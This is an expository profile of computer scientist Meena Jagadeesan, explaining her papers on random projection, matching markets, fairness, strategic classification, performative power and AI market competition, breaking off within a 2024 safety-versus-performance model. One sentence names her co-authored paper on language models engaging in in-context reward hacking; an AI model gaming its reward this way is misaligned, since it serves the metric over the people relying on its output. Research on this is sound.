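# Meena Jagadeesan: education, research on incentives in machine learning, and career to 2026

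## Harvard and the first research papers, 2016 to 2020

Meena Jagadeesan is a computer scientist whose research combines machine learning and economics. She studies what happens when AI models interact with people, companies and other models whose goals differ. The University of Pennsylvania lists her as an assistant professor on its *Computer and Information Science* page.

Two terms from economics come up throughout her work. An incentive is what a person, company or model stands to gain from one action over another. An equilibrium is a state in which no participant can do better by changing only their own choice. For example, anyone in a seated concert audience can get a better view by standing up, so each person has an incentive to stand. Once everyone is standing, nobody sees better than before, but a person who sits down alone sees only backs. The standing crowd is therefore an equilibrium,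 even though everyone would be more comfortable if they all sat down.

Jagadeesan's first research was in pure mathematics. In 2016, in her last year of high school, she won second place for basic research in the Intel Science Talent Search, a US science competition, with a project in algebraic combinatorics. The prize was $75,000, according to Society for Science's *Innovative Teen Scientists Win more than $1 Million in Awards* (2016).

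She then went to Harvard, where she took a bachelor's and a master's degree in a joint programme. On her own page, Jagadeesan lists the subjects of the A.B. and S.M. together as "computer science, math, and statistics", but the Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships, in *About Meena Jagadeesan*, list an AB in computer science and mathematics and an MS in computer science, while mentioning that she also studied statistics. Jelani Nelson, who works on algorithms for very large data sets, advised her. Her 2020 undergraduate thesis, *The Performance of Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms: Beyond the Classical Framework*, won a Hoopes Prize, a Harvard award for undergraduate work.

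She also won three national awards as a student: a Barry Goldwater Scholarship in 2018, a Siebel Scholarship for 2019–2020, and the Computing Research Association's Outstanding Undergraduate Researcher Award in 2020. *2018 Goldwater Scholars by Institution State* (2018) listed her career goal as earning a doctorate in theoretical computer science and doing research in algorithms.

### Sparse random projection

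A program that sorts email or documents often represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each word in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, each vector has 100,000 entries, nearly all of them zero. Random projection shortens each vector to m numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix with m rows, where m is much smaller than the size of the vocabulary.

The aim is to change the vector's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) as little as possible. The distance between two documents is the length of the difference between their vectors, so a projection that keeps lengths roughly right keeps distances roughly right too. More exactly, for an allowed error ε and a failure probability δ, the random matrix A should satisfy

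(1 − ε)‖x‖ ≤ ‖Ax‖ ≤ (1 + ε)‖x‖

with probability above 1 − δ. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, from 1984, guarantees that on the order of ε⁻² ln(1/δ) rows are enough, however long the original vector is. Nelson and Kasper Green Larsen later proved that for some data sets no method can shrink the data further than this, as Harvard's engineering school reported in *making big data little smaller*.

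Speed depends on how many of the matrix's entries are nonzero. A matrix full of random numbers takes m multiplications for every nonzero entry of the vector. A sparse matrix takes only s, where the sparsity s is the number of nonzero entries in each column, so a higher "sparsity" means a less sparse matrix. Each of these entries is +1/√s or −1/√s at random, so each word goes into s of the m output slots, or buckets, with a random sign in each. The fastest choice is s = 1, called feature hashing, which Kilian Weinberger and colleagues introduced in 2009 for tasks such as spam filtering. Each word goes into a single bucket, and words that land in the same bucket add up or cancel.

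Suppose an email contains the word "free" three times, the word "prize" four times and nothing else. Its vector is (3, 4), which has length 5. If the two words go into different buckets, the length is still 5. If they share a bucket, the length becomes 7 when their signs agree, which is 40 per cent too high, and 1 when they disagree, which is 80 per cent too low.

An email with 25 different words, each used once, also has length 5, but a single collision changes its length only to about 5.2 or 4.8. More words mean more collisions, but the signs are random, so the errors partly cancel. This is why s = 1 fails on vectors in which a few large entries account for most of the length, since one unlucky collision in such a vector can badly distort its length.

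With s = 2, each word adds its count, divided by √2, to two buckets. If "free" and "prize" share one bucket, the length becomes about 6.1 or 3.6, which is within a 30 per cent tolerance. The length becomes 7 or 1 only if the words share both buckets and the two errors have the same sign. With 1,000 buckets, that happens about once in a million draws, compared with once in a thousand for s = 1. But at a 10 per cent tolerance s = 2 does worse, because any single shared bucket is a failure and s = 2 produces about four times as many of them. So it isn't obvious when a larger s helps, or by how much.

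For s = 1, Freksen, Kamma and Larsen had settled in 2018 which vectors are safe. Jagadeesan (2019), in *Understanding Sparse JL for Feature Hashing*, did the same for general s. Her measure of how concentrated a vector is, is the ratio of its largest entry to its length: 0.8 for the two-word email and 0.2 for the 25-word one. Let v be the largest ratio such that the length guarantee holds for every vector at or below it. She worked out v, up to constant factors, for small ε and δ:

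- With fewer than about ε⁻² ln(1/δ) rows, v is 0. Even vectors that spread their length very evenly can fail.
- With enough rows, v is 1, so every vector is safe. A larger s lowers the number of rows this takes, up to a point.
- In between, v is about √(εs) · min( ln(mε/p)/p , √(ln(mε²/p)/p) ), where p = ln(1/δ). For some values of s and m only the second term in the minimum applies.

She proved that vectors below the threshold are safe and that some vectors only a constant factor above it fail, so the trade-off is tight. The ratio that the projection can handle grows with √s, so choosing a matrix with s = 4 instead of s = 1 roughly doubles that ratio but takes four times as much computation.

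The proof concerns the error in the squared length, which is a sum over pairs of features that share a bucket. In the two-word email with s = 1, the squared length goes from 25 to 25 ± 24. Jagadeesan bounded the moments of this error (the averages of its powers) by analyzing the matrix one row at a time and then combining the rows. She showed that the threshold could not be much higher using only one kind of bad vector, with 1/v² nonzero entries all equal to v.

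She then tried small values of s on 11,314 newsgroup documents and 39,861 emails from Enron's senior management. For each setting she drew 100 random matrices and counted how often a vector's length changed by more than 7 per cent. With 1,000 rows, s = 4 cut these failures by a factor of four compared with s = 1, while s = 8 and s = 16 cut them by a factor of ten. The gains were smaller with fewer rows. In separate tests on artificial vectors, a smaller s sometimes did better when m was very large, which fits the reversal in the two-word example. She measured only vector lengths, not distances between documents or the accuracy of a classifier, so the experiments don't show how much better a spam filter would get.

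Jagadeesan gave an oral presentation of the paper at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, in 2019. She was its only author.

### Markets and fairness

By then she had already started working on economic questions. In 2018 she and Alexander Wei published *Varying the Number of Signals in Matching Markets*. In a matching market, such as hiring, both sides have to choose each other. Applying takes little effort, so applicants apply widely, and employers can't tell who would accept an offer. Applicants can also tell every employer that it is their first choice, so some markets limit how many signals of interest each applicant can send. The American Economic Association, for example, lets candidates for academic jobs signal interest to at most two schools.

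*Optimal Signaling Mechanisms for One-round Matching Markets* (Dani, Harris and colleagues, 2026) summarises Jagadeesan and Wei's work on how many signals each applicant should get. In their model, applicants rank the firms at random, and each firm gives each applicant a random score between 0 and 1. Applicants care about how high they ranked the firm that hires them, and firms care about the score of the person they hire. In equilibrium, either everyone ignores the signals, or applicants signal their k favourite firms and each firm sets two score cutoffs, a lower one for applicants who signalled and a higher one for those who didn't. Under some conditions on what the two sides value, the best k is never more than four.

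Real markets often allow more signals. In US medical residency applications, family medicine allows 5 and orthopaedic surgery 30. The model does not prove that 30 is a mistake, because it has a single round of offers and no interviews, while residency programmes use signals to decide whom to interview. It also assumes that all signals are identical. Dani and colleagues instead let applicants rank their signals as first choice, second choice and so on. Their goal was slightly different, to maximise the share of applicants who get an offer. That share peaks at about 68 per cent with three identical signals per applicant, but with ranked signals it keeps rising towards about 75 per cent as the number of signals grows. Much of the case for allowing very few signals therefore seems to depend on firms not knowing how applicants rank them.

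Her next two papers in this area were about fairness. The first concerned online advertising, where a platform typically sells each ad slot to the highest bidder. If two software engineers are equally qualified but one has small children, companies that sell children's products may outbid employers for the parent's attention. The parent then sees fewer job ads, even though no employer has bid unfairly. Showing everyone the same number of ads in each category is a poor remedy, because a user looking for daycare doesn't want to see fewer daycare ads so that everyone gets the same number of credit card offers.

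Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2019), in *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions*, proposed a two-part remedy. Across categories, users name the kinds of ad they care about, and the platform guarantees that nobody else sees more ads of those kinds than they do. Within a category, the platform gives each advertiser a chance at the slot proportional to its bid raised to a power l, rather than always choosing the highest bidder.

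The main result for this second part is a trade-off, set by l, between the total value of the winning bids and how much an advertiser's bids may differ between similar users. With ten advertisers and l = 4, the bids behind the displayed ads add up to at least 62 per cent of what the highest-bidder rule would give. The fairness guarantee holds only if advertisers bid similar amounts for similar users. For two users who are 0.1 apart on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, an advertiser may bid at most about 5 per cent more for one than for the other. Raising l to 10 increases the 62 per cent to 82 per cent, but tightens the limit on bids to about 2 per cent. The platform does not need to know which users count as similar, but whoever checks that advertisers keep to the limit does.

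The rule also discourages an advertiser from posing as several smaller ones to improve its chances, because raising each bid to the power l gives the split bids less total weight. With l = 2, a single bid of 4 has a weight of 16, while two bids of 2 have a combined weight of 8.

In the second fairness paper, *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (2020), Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan studied sequences of decisions, such as when a company hires a team and later promotes someone from it. They started from individual fairness, the principle that similar people should have similar chances of each outcome, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had introduced earlier. They proved that two steps that are each fair can be arbitrarily unfair in combination.

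For example, suppose four equally good candidates, A, B, C and D, apply for two places. The company flips a coin and hires either A and B or C and D, so each candidate has a 50 per cent chance. Later the manager promotes the whole team if it is A and B, and nobody if it is C and D. An auditor who looks at either step alone finds nothing wrong, because the manager treats teammates identically, but C and D could never have been promoted. In a less contrived example, a company with no ill will always puts minority employees on a team with a more experienced mentor from the majority. If it then promotes the strongest member of each team, it can severely reduce the minority employees' chances of promotion.

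Dwork and colleagues also found a condition that prevents this. They take every combination of a person and a team and group together those that any permitted promotion rule would have to treat alike. The hiring step is safe if similar people have similar chances of landing in each group. In the coin-flip example, if managers can treat teams differently, A and C never land in the same group, so the hiring step doesn't meet the condition. A company that meets the condition can leave its exact promotion rule open, but whoever designs the hiring step has to know what kinds of rule the company might use later.

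## Berkeley and the study of people who react to algorithms, 2020 to 2022

Jagadeesan started a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2020. In her first year, her advisers were Moritz Hardt, Michael I. Jordan and Jacob Steinhardt, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021). By her third year, her profile on Underline, a site for conference talks, named only Jordan and Steinhardt. Hardt had moved to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Germany, but he and Jagadeesan continued to write papers together.

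Jordan belongs to both the computer science and statistics departments, and works on the theory of machine learning and its links with economics. Steinhardt, a statistician, works on making machine learning systems reliable and safe.

Jagadeesan lists three fellowships that supported her doctorate: a Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowship (2020–2022), a Berkeley Fellowship (2020–2023) and an Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship (2021–2025). The Soros programme gives immigrants and children of immigrants $90,000 each over two years. It chose 30 fellows from 2,211 applicants in her year, according to Stanford News' *Six Stanford affiliates named Paul and Daisy Soros Fellows* (2020). Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned with risks from advanced AI, had 397 applicants for its 2021 class.

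She did much of her early work at Berkeley with Celestine Mendler-Dünner, who later moved to the same institute in Tübingen. Their three papers are about people who change their behaviour in response to an algorithm.

### Strategic classification

Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a credit score of at least 620. An applicant with a score of 600 may pay off a credit card early to get over the line. Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects change their features (here, the score) to get a better decision. Hardt and three colleagues proposed the usual model in 2016. It assumes that people know the rule exactly and respond in the way that leaves them best off. A person with features x picks new features x′ to maximise

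γ f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where f(x′) is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, γ is what acceptance is worth to the person, and c is the cost of the change.

If a loan is worth $500 to each applicant and every extra point costs $10, applicants will pay for up to 50 points. Someone with a score of 600 spends $200 to reach the 620 cutoff, but someone with 560 would have to spend $600, so they do nothing. Nobody pays to go past 620, because further points bring no benefit. The bank should therefore see a spike of applicants at exactly 620 and nobody from 571 to 619.

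Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) pointed out in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that real data often look nothing like this. The distribution of US credit scores from 2003 is smooth, even though 620 was a common cutoff for prime-rate loans. Yelp rounds ratings to the nearest half star, which gives restaurants a reason to post fake reviews, but researchers found no significant jump at the rounding points.

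The credit data are fairly weak evidence, because lenders use different cutoffs and look at more than the score. A field experiment in Kenya provides stronger evidence, because some participants knew the exact rule. Daniel Björkegren and colleagues rewarded people if an app guessed that they had high incomes. People who could see how the app weighed each behaviour tended to change in the right direction, though by widely varying amounts, while those who couldn't often didn't get the direction right.

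The spike does appear when someone has full control over the score. Until a reform in 2012, teachers in New York who graded high school exit exams raised some students' scores just over the pass mark, which left a visible spike in the scores. The spike disappeared after the reform, although students still had good reason to want to pass.

The standard assumption also causes problems when the bank retrains its model on new data. This is a case of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the behaviour or data it is meant to predict. Juan Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced the framework in 2020, call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that results from its use.

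Suppose that, before anyone games their score, loan applicants above 620 will probably repay and those below 620 probably won't. With the cutoff at 620, most of the people who raise their scores to reach it are bad risks, so the bank raises the cutoff. If everyone games, the cutoff eventually settles. But if a few people never react, then once the cutoff reaches, say, 640, the only applicants with scores from 620 to 639 are people who did nothing, and most of them would repay. The bank drops the cutoff back to 620 and the cycle starts again. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that no stable cutoff exists if any fraction of people, however small, never reacts while everyone else follows the standard model. In their simulation of 100,000 people, about 1 per cent was enough to cause large swings.

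A bank that believed the standard model could instead plan ahead and set the cutoff at 670. Everyone who started at 620 or above can afford to reach it, and nobody else can. But an applicant who started at 620 now spends $500 to get a loan worth $500. If some applicants don't react, the bank also turns away people who would have repaid. Jagadeesan and colleagues considered a broad class of models in which nobody spends more than acceptance is worth and nobody loses out when the cutoff falls. Of these models, the standard one leads to the highest cutoff and the highest social burden, which is the average cost qualified people pay to be accepted.

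Their alternative, noisy response, assumes each person aims for the true cutoff plus a random error. One applicant aims for 610 and falls short, while another aims for 635 and overshoots. Nobody spends more than the loan is worth. The errors smooth out the spike and fill the gap below it, so a locally stable cutoff (roughly, one that no small adjustment would improve) exists even if some people never react. In simulations, larger errors lowered both the best cutoff and the social burden.

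A bank could estimate the size of the errors by asking people what they think the rule is, without trying out bad cutoffs on them. However, the results on cutoffs are for a single feature, such as a score, and the simulated populations are artificial. The errors also average out to zero in this model, so the bank would need a different one if a rumour put the cutoff at 650 and most people erred in the same direction.

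### Learning from each deployment

Often the only way to find out how people will react to a model is to deploy it. A traffic app's predictions, for example, affect which roads drivers take and therefore the travel times themselves. In *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022), Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner studied how to find a good model in this situation without deploying too many bad ones.

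They judge a model θ by its performative risk, which is its average loss ℓ on the data D(θ) that appear once it is in use:

PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ).

Regret adds up, over all the models deployed, how much higher this risk was than the lowest risk available.

This resembles a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a gambler who pulls one arm learns only what that arm pays, except that a company that deploys a model also learns about other models. It sees the resulting data, such as how long each trip took, so it can calculate how any other model would have scored on the same trips. The only thing it doesn't know is how the trips would have changed if the other model had been in use.

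For example, suppose model A has an error of 0.2 on the data collected while it is in use, and model B would have an error of 0.5 on the same data. If the shift in data from switching to B can change B's error by at most 0.1, B's error in use would be at least 0.4, so the company can rule out B without deploying it. In general, let ε be the most that the data can shift per unit of distance between two models, and L the most that the loss can change per unit of shift in the data. The error of an untried model θ′ in use then differs from its error on θ's data by at most Lε‖θ − θ′‖.

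The algorithm deploys a spread of models, uses these limits to discard models that can't be the best, and repeats the process more finely with those that remain. After T deployments its regret is at most about

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) · (Lε)^(d/(d+2)),

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here d is roughly the number of dimensions over which the near-best models are spread. The standard bandit guarantee looks like the second term, except that Lε is replaced by a larger number that also includes how fast the loss changes from one model to the next.

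With T = 10,000 and d = 2, √T is 100 and T^(3/4) is 1,000. If people barely react to the model, ε and the second term are both close to 0, so the average regret per deployment is on the order of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the standard method.

The regret doesn't depend on how irregular the loss function is, because the company already knows that function and only has to explore how people react. But the company needs enough data to estimate the errors of all its candidate models at once, and for very flexible kinds of model the standard bandit guarantee may be better.

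The biggest practical problem is that the company has to know ε in advance, and it usually won't. If its guess is too low, it may throw away the best model. Every trial also affects real people. Jagadeesan and colleagues think the public benefits when a company can discard bad models without testing them, but they also want limits on what counts as a safe experiment.

### Performative power

Regret of this kind counts only prediction errors, and a company can reduce those without learning anything new about people. It can make people easier to predict instead. A video platform might reward creators for making the same kind of video every week, since the audience for those is easier to forecast. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how far a firm can change its users' behaviour by changing its algorithm:

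P = sup_{f∈F} (1/|U|) Σ_{u∈U} E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

U is the set of users and F is the set of changes the firm could make. A user's current behaviour is z(u), and z_f(u) is what the user would do after change f. Performative power is the furthest that any one of these changes would move users' behaviour on average.

Suppose four viewers watch 2, 2, 5 and 0 hours of political videos a week, and the platform could change its recommendations in two ways. One would change these figures to 3, 4, 5 and 1, and the other to 1, 2, 1 and 0. If increases and decreases both count as positive changes, the average change is 1 hour in the first case and 1.25 hours in the second. The platform's performative power over political viewing is the larger average, 1.25 hours.

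An outsider can't test every possible change, but measuring the effect of any one gives a lower bound on performative power. Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam estimated in 2015 that showing a search ad in the first slot instead of the second brings 0.0048 more clicks per showing, a 21 per cent increase over the second slot's average of about 0.0233. Hardt and colleagues concluded that the search company's performative power over clicks was at least 0.0048, assuming that the ads one person sees don't affect what other people click.

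They also proved that a firm training only on past data has a risk at most 4LP above the lowest it could reach by steering people, so a firm with very little performative power has little reason to steer them.

Regulators more often look at market share. To calculate it, they have to decide which companies are in the market, which is hard when a platform serves viewers, creators and advertisers at once. Accounts are usually free, so someone who signed up once and never came back can count as much as a daily user. Measuring performative power doesn't require defining the market. A competitor that a regulator overlooks still affects the result, because users with somewhere else to go are harder to steer.

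If the bank from earlier is the only lender, it can raise its cutoff from 620 to 670, because applicants will spend up to $500 to get the loan. If applicants have another option worth $400 to them, they will spend only $100 to get this loan, and the bank's best cutoff is 630.

For two identical banks, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and performative power can give very different results. Each bank has half the market, so the index, which adds up the squares of the percentage shares, is 5,000 out of a possible 10,000. But applicants go to whichever bank has the lower cutoff, and competition pushes both cutoffs down to the lowest level at which a bank doesn't lose money. If one bank then raises its cutoff, its applicants go to the other and behave as before, so each bank has a performative power of zero in this equilibrium.

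This result depends on identical services and free switching. On a real platform, habits and existing contacts make it harder to leave. Firms with little power individually could also have a lot together if they colluded.

Performative power does not measure harm either, since a change that helps people find videos they like counts as much as one that gets them addicted. Hours and clicks have no common scale, so no single number marks the point at which a firm becomes dominant. Hardt and colleagues suggest using the measure to flag markets that deserve a closer look, which seems about right.

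### Learning stable matches

Jagadeesan also studied platforms such as Lyft and TaskRabbit, which match customers with providers and set the payments between them. The platform has to learn what people want while it is already matching them, and people who get a bad deal may leave. In *Learning Equilibria in Matching Markets from Bandit Feedback* (2021), Jagadeesan, Alexander Wei and colleagues examined how a platform can reach a stable outcome, in which nobody would rather be unmatched and no two people could both do better by pairing up at a price of their own. Her co-authors included both her advisers and Wei, with whom she had written the earlier paper on signals.

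In their example, Charlene needs a job done and values Percy's work at $9 and Quinn's at $12. The job would cost Percy $5 to do and Quinn $10, so hiring Percy creates $4 of value and hiring Quinn creates $2. The outcome is stable if Charlene hires Percy for between $5 and $7. Percy would refuse less than $5, and if Charlene paid more than $7, she would keep less than $2, so she and Quinn could both gain by making their own deal.

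Suppose the platform misjudges these values and has Charlene hire Quinn for $11. Charlene gains $1 and Percy gets nothing, but together they could have had $4, which is $3 more. The paper introduces a measure called Subset Instability, which is the largest such shortfall over all groups of people in the market. It also equals the smallest subsidy that would stop anyone from wanting to leave. Here the platform could pay Charlene $2 and Percy $1.

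Earlier work had measured only the loss in total value, which is $2 in this case. That measure does not depend on prices. If Charlene hires Percy for $9, the total value is as high as it can be, so the loss is zero. But Charlene gains nothing and has good reason to go to Quinn, so the Subset Instability is $2.

To learn the values, the platform keeps a range of plausible values for each person with each possible partner. In every round it treats the top of each range as the true value, computes a stable set of matches and prices, and narrows the ranges using noisy feedback such as ratings. If it overestimates Quinn, it matches Charlene with Quinn, and the feedback corrects the mistake. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that if the ranges contain the true values, the instability in any round is at most the combined width of the ranges for the matched pairs. So a round can be very unstable only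 when the values for its matched pairs are still uncertain, and the feedback from that round reduces that uncertainty.

How long this takes depends on what preferences have in common. The table gives the bounds on total instability, ignoring constants and logarithms, when the same N people take part in all T rounds. The last column shows how making the market 100 times larger would change the number of rounds needed for a given average instability per person.

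| Preferences | Bound on total instability | Rounds needed in the larger market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No known pattern | N^(3/2) · √T | 100 times as many |
| Linear in d known traits of the partner | d · N · √T | About the same |
| Determined by which of k types each person belongs to | k · √(NT) | About one-hundredth as many |

No algorithm can do much better than the result in the first row, so a large platform needs some pattern in people's preferences to learn quickly. If there are only a few types of people, the platform learns about many other people from each match.

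If finding an alternative takes effort, the platform can charge users up to roughly the cost of that effort without driving them away. It may lose money while it is learning, but the paper shows that it can eventually make a profit.

The model assumes that preferences never change, each person has one partner at a time, and people give honest feedback. The last assumption may fail on a platform where ratings affect prices, because customers have an incentive to write a bad review if they expect it to lower the price. NeurIPS chose the paper for a spotlight presentation, and the full version appeared in the *Journal of the ACM*. *Learning in Matching Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies a related problem in which matched people play a zero-sum game, so one person's gain is the other's loss. It also uses optimistic estimates, and the average regret per round again shrinks towards zero.

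## Competition between platforms, creators and model providers, 2022 to 2025

In most of Jagadeesan's first papers at Berkeley, one bank or platform sets a rule and many people react to it. Those people don't compete with one another, so an applicant who pays off a credit card doesn't make it harder for the next applicant to get a loan. From 2022 she studied markets in which several parties want the same thing, such as creators who want the same viewers or AI companies that want the same users. She had already touched on competition in her work on performative power, where a second bank greatly reduced what the first could make its applicants do. She uses the term "machine learning ecosystems" for models together with the users, companies and other models they interact with.

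Nika Haghtalab, a machine learning theorist at Berkeley, was one of her main collaborators on these questions. Their first paper together, *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (2023), written with Jordan, is about platforms that compete for users while learning from their data. Steinhardt joined them for their next paper.

### When better predictions help fewer users

Training a larger model on more data usually makes a company's predictions more accurate. Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues showed in *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (2023) that when competing companies all improve their models this way, their users can end up with less accurate predictions overall.

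Suppose three model providers, companies that each train a model, compete for users. Each provider must choose one of two labels and predict it for everyone. Users pick a provider whose prediction is correct for them, and choose at random if the providers are all right or all wrong.

If 30 per cent of users have the minority label, all three providers predict the majority label and each gets a third of the users. A provider that switched would get only 30 per cent, so none does, and users with the minority label get a wrong prediction from every provider. If 40 per cent have the minority label, a provider that switches raises its share from 33 per cent to 40. The other two split the remaining 60 per cent, and neither follows because its share would fall from 30 per cent to 20. Every user can then find a provider that predicts correctly.

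The Bayes risk, the lowest error any predictor could reach with the information available, is 30 per cent in the first case and 40 per cent in the second. But social welfare, here the accuracy of the predictions people end up using, is higher in the second.

These are two different groups of users, so the comparison doesn't show that an improvement can do harm. Jagadeesan and her co-authors show this with an example in which only the providers' information changes. Restated for music apps, the example has 100 listeners, of whom 60 want pop and 40 want folk. Three apps that know nothing about individual listeners will split up, two playing pop and one playing folk, and everyone is happy with at least one app. Then all the apps learn each listener's age. Of the 50 older listeners, 30 want folk and 20 want pop, so the apps still split up. But of the 50 younger ones, 40 want pop and only 10 want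 folk. An app that played folk to them would get 10 listeners instead of about 17, so all three play pop.

| What the apps know | Listeners a single app would disappoint | Listeners who can't find a suitable app |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 40 | 0 |
| Age | 30 | 10 |
| Each listener's taste | 0 | 0 |

The general formula treats each group of users who look alike to the providers separately. Let α(x) be the share of the group with features x that has the minority label. With m equally well-known providers, the share of all users who get a wrong prediction in equilibrium is

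E[ α(x) · 1(α(x) < 1/m) ],

where the second factor is 1 if the minority is smaller than 1/m and 0 if it is larger. With ten providers, a minority of just over 10 per cent is enough for some provider to cater to it.

This share can never exceed the Bayes risk, which is the average of α(x). So in this model, users are never worse off with several providers than with the best possible single one. But an improvement in the information that all the providers share can hurt users.

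With only two equally well-known providers, the cutoff is one half and better information never hurts users, but it can if one provider is better known. Suppose the larger provider gets 70 per cent of users whenever both make the same prediction. If the minority is just under 30 per cent of users, both providers predict the majority label and almost 30 per cent of users get a wrong prediction. If the minority is just above 30 per cent, the smaller provider gains by predicting differently while the larger one gains by copying it, so both choose at random. With a minority of 31 per cent, only about 2 per cent of users get a wrong prediction. But in two of the three settings that Jagadeesan and colleagues tried with unequal providers, better information always helped.

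They also ran simulations with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos of ten kinds of things, such as ships and frogs. Each of 50,000 images stood for a user who wanted it labeled correctly. Between three and eight providers started from the same pretrained network, and each trained a simple classifier on top of it. The providers took turns adjusting their classifiers to win more users until their market shares settled.

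With three providers and two classes, users did better when all the providers built on the VGG16 network than on AlexNet, although a single provider would have made substantially more errors with VGG16. With ten classes, users did better with ResNet18 than with VGG16 for every number of providers, again despite ResNet18's higher Bayes risk. The pattern is irregular, however. In the two-class task, AlexNet did better than the stronger ResNet50 with five or eight providers but worse with three or four. The simulations confirm that, even outside a toy example, users can do better with a less accurate network, but they don't provide a rule for when to expect this.

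The assumption that all providers have the same information fits companies that fine-tune the same pretrained model better than companies that each build their own. Users also have to find out which provider is right for them. This is easy with songs, but someone who asks three chatbots about a rash may not be able to tell which answer is correct. The providers in the model also can't change their prices or collect more data.

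Later work has extended the question to generative models, which produce text or images and often have many good answers to choose from. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) models producers who use AI and compete for customers or attention. Raghavan found that competition favours diverse models, and that a model with excellent benchmark scores may have little value in a competitive market. He tested this by having language models play Scattergories, a word game that rewards answers that are both correct and unique. For an animal beginning with C, "cat" is correct but a poor choice if everyone else writes it too.

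Raghavan expects competition to prevent lasting uniformity, which seems to contradict the music example. The results probably differ because a shared answer is still rewarded in the music example but not in Scattergories. When all three apps play pop to the younger listeners, each still gets a third of them. Better models therefore seem more likely to make a market uniform when one answer suits most people than when originality is rewarded.

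In *Market Games for Generative Models*, Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026) dropped the assumption that providers can build any predictor they like. In their market, platforms choose from a shared pool of generative models. Whether they choose similar models depends on each model's average performance and its appeal to particular groups of users. A larger pool doesn't necessarily make users better off or the market more varied. This fits the 2023 result quite well, since in both cases users may not benefit when all the competitors get better options.

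### What creators choose to make

On a platform such as Netflix or Spotify, the people who make the content also compete. In *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (2022), Jagadeesan, Nikhil Garg of Cornell Tech, and Steinhardt asked when creators would specialise in different genres and when they would all make the same kind of content.

In their model, a user is a vector that records how much they like each attribute of a film, such as drama or comedy, and a film is a vector p that records how much of each it offers. The platform multiplies the matching entries, adds up the results and shows each user the film with the highest total. The direction of a film's vector is its genre, and the length is its quality. A creator's profit is

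(number of users won) − ‖p‖^β,

where a larger exponent β makes high quality more expensive relative to low quality.

Suppose one user cares only about drama and another only about comedy. A film with one unit of drama or one unit of comedy costs 1. A film with one unit of each can win both users. As a vector it has length √2, so it costs 2^(β/2), which is about 1.4 if β is 1, 2 if β is 2, and 4 if β is 4. The mixed film costs less than two separate films when β is below 2. When β is above 2 it costs more, so creators specialise.

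With two equally large groups of users and this way of measuring length, the cutoff is

β* = 2 / (1 − cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the two groups' vectors. The drama fan and the comedy fan are at a right angle, which gives 2. At 60 degrees their tastes overlap and the cutoff is 4. As their tastes become identical it goes to infinity, because a film for one is then a film for both. The number of creators doesn't matter.

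Even when creators specialise, they choose what to make at random in equilibrium, rather than one making dramas and the other comedies. If a creator always made the same film, a rival could make a slightly better one and take its audience. With two creators and β above 2, there is an equilibrium in which they choose from every mix between pure drama and pure comedy, and fairly even mixes are the most likely. Pure drama and pure comedy replace these mixes only as the number of creators grows without limit.

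Specialising also raises creators' profits. With two creators and β = 4, each spends 0.5 and wins one user on average, leaving a profit of 0.5. When all creators make the same genre, they keep spending on quality until their profit is zero. So specialisation can give people films closer to their taste while weakening the pressure to make them good. Jagadeesan and colleagues left open whether users gain overall.

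They estimated the cutoff from 100,000 film ratings by 943 users of MovieLens, a recommendation site. The cutoff generally fell as the algorithm used more numbers to describe each user, so a platform might get more varied content just by using a more detailed algorithm. But the ratings don't cover what films cost or how film-makers respond to recommendations, so they can't show whether creators behave as the model predicts.

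The model also assumes that the platform knows what people like and shows it to them. Many platforms instead rank content by engagement, such as clicks. Jagadeesan studied this kind of ranking with Nicole Immorlica and Brendan Lucier of Microsoft Research New England, where she was an intern in the summers of 2023 and 2024. Their paper *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who can attract engagement by investing in quality, using tricks such as clickbait, or doing both.

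In equilibrium, content with more tricks also tends to have higher quality, and the same correlation appears in Twitter data. The average quality of what users consume can fall when tricks take more effort to produce. This can happen if users tolerate tricks only in content that is otherwise worth their time. Creators who use tricks then have to put effort into quality too, and when they give up the tricks, they can keep users with lower-quality content. Ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than random recommendations, and it can produce less engagement than ranking by quality.

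Immorlica, Lucier and Jagadeesan also worked with Kate Donahue and Aleksandrs Slivkins on *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2024. Jagadeesan co-wrote another ICML 2024 paper, *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, with Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and Steinhardt.

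### Safety and market entry

*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) described a force that helps newcomers compete with large AI companies. Those companies can afford more data and computing power, and many people worry that nobody will be able to catch up with them. But an established company also has more to lose from a scandal about unsafe outputs, so it has to give up some performance for safety, while a newcomer can put more of its data towards performance. *PNAS* published the paper in October 2025 as *Safety versus performance*.

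Each company in the model starts with a set of questions and labels each one with either the most useful answer or the safest one. It then trains a linear regression on these labels. Its performance loss is the average squared distance between the regression's answers and the most useful ones, and its safety violation is measured the same way against the safest ones. Each company has to keep its safety violation below a limit, which is stricter for the incumbent.

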